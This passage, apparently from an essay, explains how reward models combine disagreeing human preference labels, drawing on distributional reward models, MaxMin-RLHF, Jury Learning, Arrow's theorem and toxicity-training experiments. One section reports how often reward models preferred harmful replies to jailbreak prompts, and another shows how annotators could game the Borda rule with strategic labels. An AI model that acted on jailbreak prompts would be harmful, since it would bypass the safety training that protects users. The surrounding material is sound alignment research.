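On the pluralist reading, pooling labels is like holding an election. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when labels depend on "hidden context", a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the alternatives. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't see, such as who gave it.

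Suppose annotators compare three replies about the promotion: a plan (A), a mixture of planning and sympathy (B), and sympathy alone (C). Sixty percent rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plan | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: mixture | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C: sympathy | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

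A majority prefers A to either B or C, but B has the highest average win rate, so the reward model gives B the highest score. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B.

B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But A would have won if the developer had never included C, which almost nobody would want the model to give.

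Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who want A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but users who care how a model answers political questions might.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and has mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but in 80% of comparisons they prefer the answer that leaves the grants out.

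Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Ratings could reveal the strength of people's preferences, but they would also reward those who exaggerate.

### Keeping the differences

Instead of a single score, a distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, it gives each response an average μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts:

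P(annotator prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A leads by one point and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% prefer A. If both are 3, it predicts 59%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves for the helpfulness labels alone, and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. When the labels were combined without recording which criterion applied, the share fell to 53%, a sign that information was missing.

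The researchers then used pairs of safe and harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. A second version of the distributional model did so in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers used its average scores, but in only 13.4% when they scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

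In that dataset, much of the spread came from two known criteria. With ordinary labels, careless mistakes also widen the predicted range, so cautious scoring would penalize responses for being hard to judge.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of like-minded annotators. Their method has three steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels.
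2. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
3. Find the group that the chat model currently serves worst, train the chat model to raise that group's score, and repeat.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 points to the majority and 2 to the minority, while the mixture is worth 6 to each. If the majority is 60% of the population, the plan has the higher average (6.8 against 6), but this method chooses the mixture because its lowest score is higher (6 against 2).

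Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. As the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%. The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat the original model's, by each group's standards:

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
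| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 in favor of the first group | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF also seems to have learned from groups of equal size. The test used only 50 prompts, so a difference of several points could be due to chance.

The method also requires a common scale for the groups' scores, which comparisons don't provide. Adding ten points to every score from one group's reward model wouldn't change its predictions about that group's choices. But it would make the group look well served, and the method might then stop optimizing for that group.

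*Jury Learning* (2022) lets the developer decide whose views count. A model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item, and the developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example by giving six of twelve seats to women. The system then draws many juries with that makeup and returns the median verdict.

The researchers tested this on toxicity ratings of online comments, from 0 to 4. The model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the annotators' group memberships was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using data on individuals. For the average rating of ten annotators, the model's error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

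The standard classifier was also much more accurate for some groups of annotators than for others. Its error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65.

Full personalization is like a jury whose only member is the user. Like any steerable model, it has to know what that user wants.

### Training when neither response is better

On the underdetermination reading, the developer should let annotators say that they have no preference. Suppose 40% choose the plan, 20% choose sympathy and 40% have no preference. Dropping the last group exaggerates support for the plan, giving a 67/33 split. Counting each of them as half a vote for each response gives 60/40. Forcing them to choose would give the same split on average if they chose at random, but habits such as picking the longer response could decide the result instead. Half votes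 still treat the two responses as equal for these annotators, which is wrong if they found the responses impossible to compare.

When annotators disagree because they know too little about the user, the model can ask the user for more information. The person who lost the promotion could say whether they want help with tomorrow's meeting or would rather talk about how they feel. If the model would otherwise choose wrongly for 40% of users, a question that settles the matter is worth asking as long as it bothers users less than 40% as much as a wrong answer would harm them. The model can learn to ask only if clarifying questions can win comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge often marked them down.

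*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that matched remedies to causes. Adding context reduced each annotator's uncertainty, and discussion reduced disagreement between annotators. Using the same remedy for both problems tended to reduce one and worsen the other.

A developer can also publish the criterion in a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. Annotators then judge whether a response follows the specification, rather than choosing the response they prefer.

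Interpreters often disagree about what a model specification requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three language models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's specification. They flagged 48.1%, 36.5% and 35.5% of the responses as problematic. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 (kappa). The paper attributes most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the principles, such as whether a response that deliberately leaves out some facts is still factual.

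More detailed rules can help. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote long definitions of three kinds of harmful content for Cisco, which sells AI security products. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Three people and three language models then used the definitions to judge whether someone in each of 392 conversations was trying to cause or obtain harm. The table shows how often each trio failed to agree unanimously:

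| Category | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The gap for nonviolent crime is large partly because human annotators sometimes mistakenly filed a conversation under a related category instead of applying the definition they were given. For harassment, the gap is about two conversations.

Berlin and Swanda treat disagreement between models as a sign that a definition is incomplete, and add a ruling for each unresolved case. For example, their sources conflicted over whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so the team debated the question and chose an answer. The labels then reflect the team's choice rather than the annotators' own views.

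In two large public discussions, Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements didn't attract broader support. They used simulated raters to measure how differently people would apply each statement. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents, so making principles vague may not help a developer get more people to accept them.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

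Suppose 80% of people choose the plan when asked once. The developer can give everyone the plan or give each person whichever response they chose. The table shows how often people would get the response they want on the next occasion:

| What the 80/20 vote reflects | Plan for everyone | Each person's earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the plan 80% of the time | 80% | 68% |
| 80% always choose the plan and 20% never do | 80% | 100% |

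If the split is noise, personalizing makes the model worse, because people who chose sympathy once would usually choose the plan next time. This is a realistic risk when people repeat only 68.0% of their choices after three days, as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The developer could reduce it by relying on the average until a user has made the same kind of choice several times.

Training on a minority group's labels can amplify noise if the labels are selected for disagreement. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a group's own reward model only on the labels that disagree with a general reward model, so that it learns how the group differs. Suppose the group truly differs on 10% of pairs, and 20% of its labels are random errors. The filter would keep the 8% of labels that reflect true differences and the 18% that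 are errors on other pairs, so 69% of the training data would be wrong. The method also weights the pairs it keeps, which might reduce the effect of these errors.

The opposite mistake is to override a real minority. In the second row of the table, giving everyone the plan fails the same 20% of people every time. If they also differ from the majority on other questions, they may get the wrong kind of answer on those questions too.

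Overriding a minority can also hide that a question is contested. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that training on majority labels made a classifier overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The evidence comes from one dataset and one type of model, and some of the two-to-one splits may have come from annotators misreading posts.

If annotators have no preference, a developer may train the model on an artifact of the task. Suppose annotators consider two responses equally good, but 60% pick the longer one because they have to pick something. With the DPO settings used earlier, the model would learn to give the longer response 98.3% of the time. Users would have to read longer answers even though the annotators didn't prefer them.

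### An experiment with five ways of handling disagreement

In an experiment presented in 2026, the way researchers handled disagreement changed how models behaved. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each of 1,761 responses for toxicity on a five-point scale. The researchers then prepared the ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models with DPO:

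| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But the amount of training data also differed. There were 5,475 individual ratings and only about 260 responses with unanimous ratings, because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. That difference alone could explain why training on the unanimous ratings had so little effect.

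Averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also merges the minority's views into a single number. Averaging also makes sense if disagreement is noise, so the results don't favor the pluralist reading. Majority voting may have done worse simply because it discards information about degree. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 5 have a majority of 3 but an average of 3.7.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, also used a single standard to score the toxicity of the trained models' responses. The experiment therefore shows which ratings worked best for training models to meet that standard, not which models would satisfy the most people.

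Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority was larger, at 0.084, though the extra data from keeping every rating may account for some of it.

### Whose labels should count

A critic can object that choosing whose labels count is a political decision that statistics can't settle. Repeated labels might show that 20% of people reliably want a chatbot to refuse certain requests, but not whether it should refuse them for everyone, for that 20% or for nobody. *Jury Learning* accepts this point and argues that developers should state whose views their models reflect.

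One reply from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences into decisions, is that developers can't stay neutral when annotators disagree. A developer who pools all the labels has already chosen a voting rule, the Borda count, and given more weight to whoever labeled more pairs. Chua and colleagues cite Conitzer and colleagues (2024) for the view that combining preferences is always a normative choice.

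Social choice theory can also show what each rule gives up. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
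- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why including the sympathetic response changed the winner in the promotion example. Holding a majority vote between each pair avoids that problem but can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Helping the worst-off group requires comparing how much different people benefit, which can't be determined from rankings alone. A developer who knows these trade-offs still has to choose a method, but can explain the choice to the people it affects.

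These results apply once the voters have been chosen, so they don't settle who should vote. When 16 online moderators designed juries for *Jury Learning*, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-White people among the original annotators. The users of their platforms had no say, and other moderators might have chosen differently. A community could let its members choose the jury, but it would first have to decide who counts as a member. For a chatbot with users in many countries, the members could be its current users, everyone its answers affect, or the citizens of each country where it operates.
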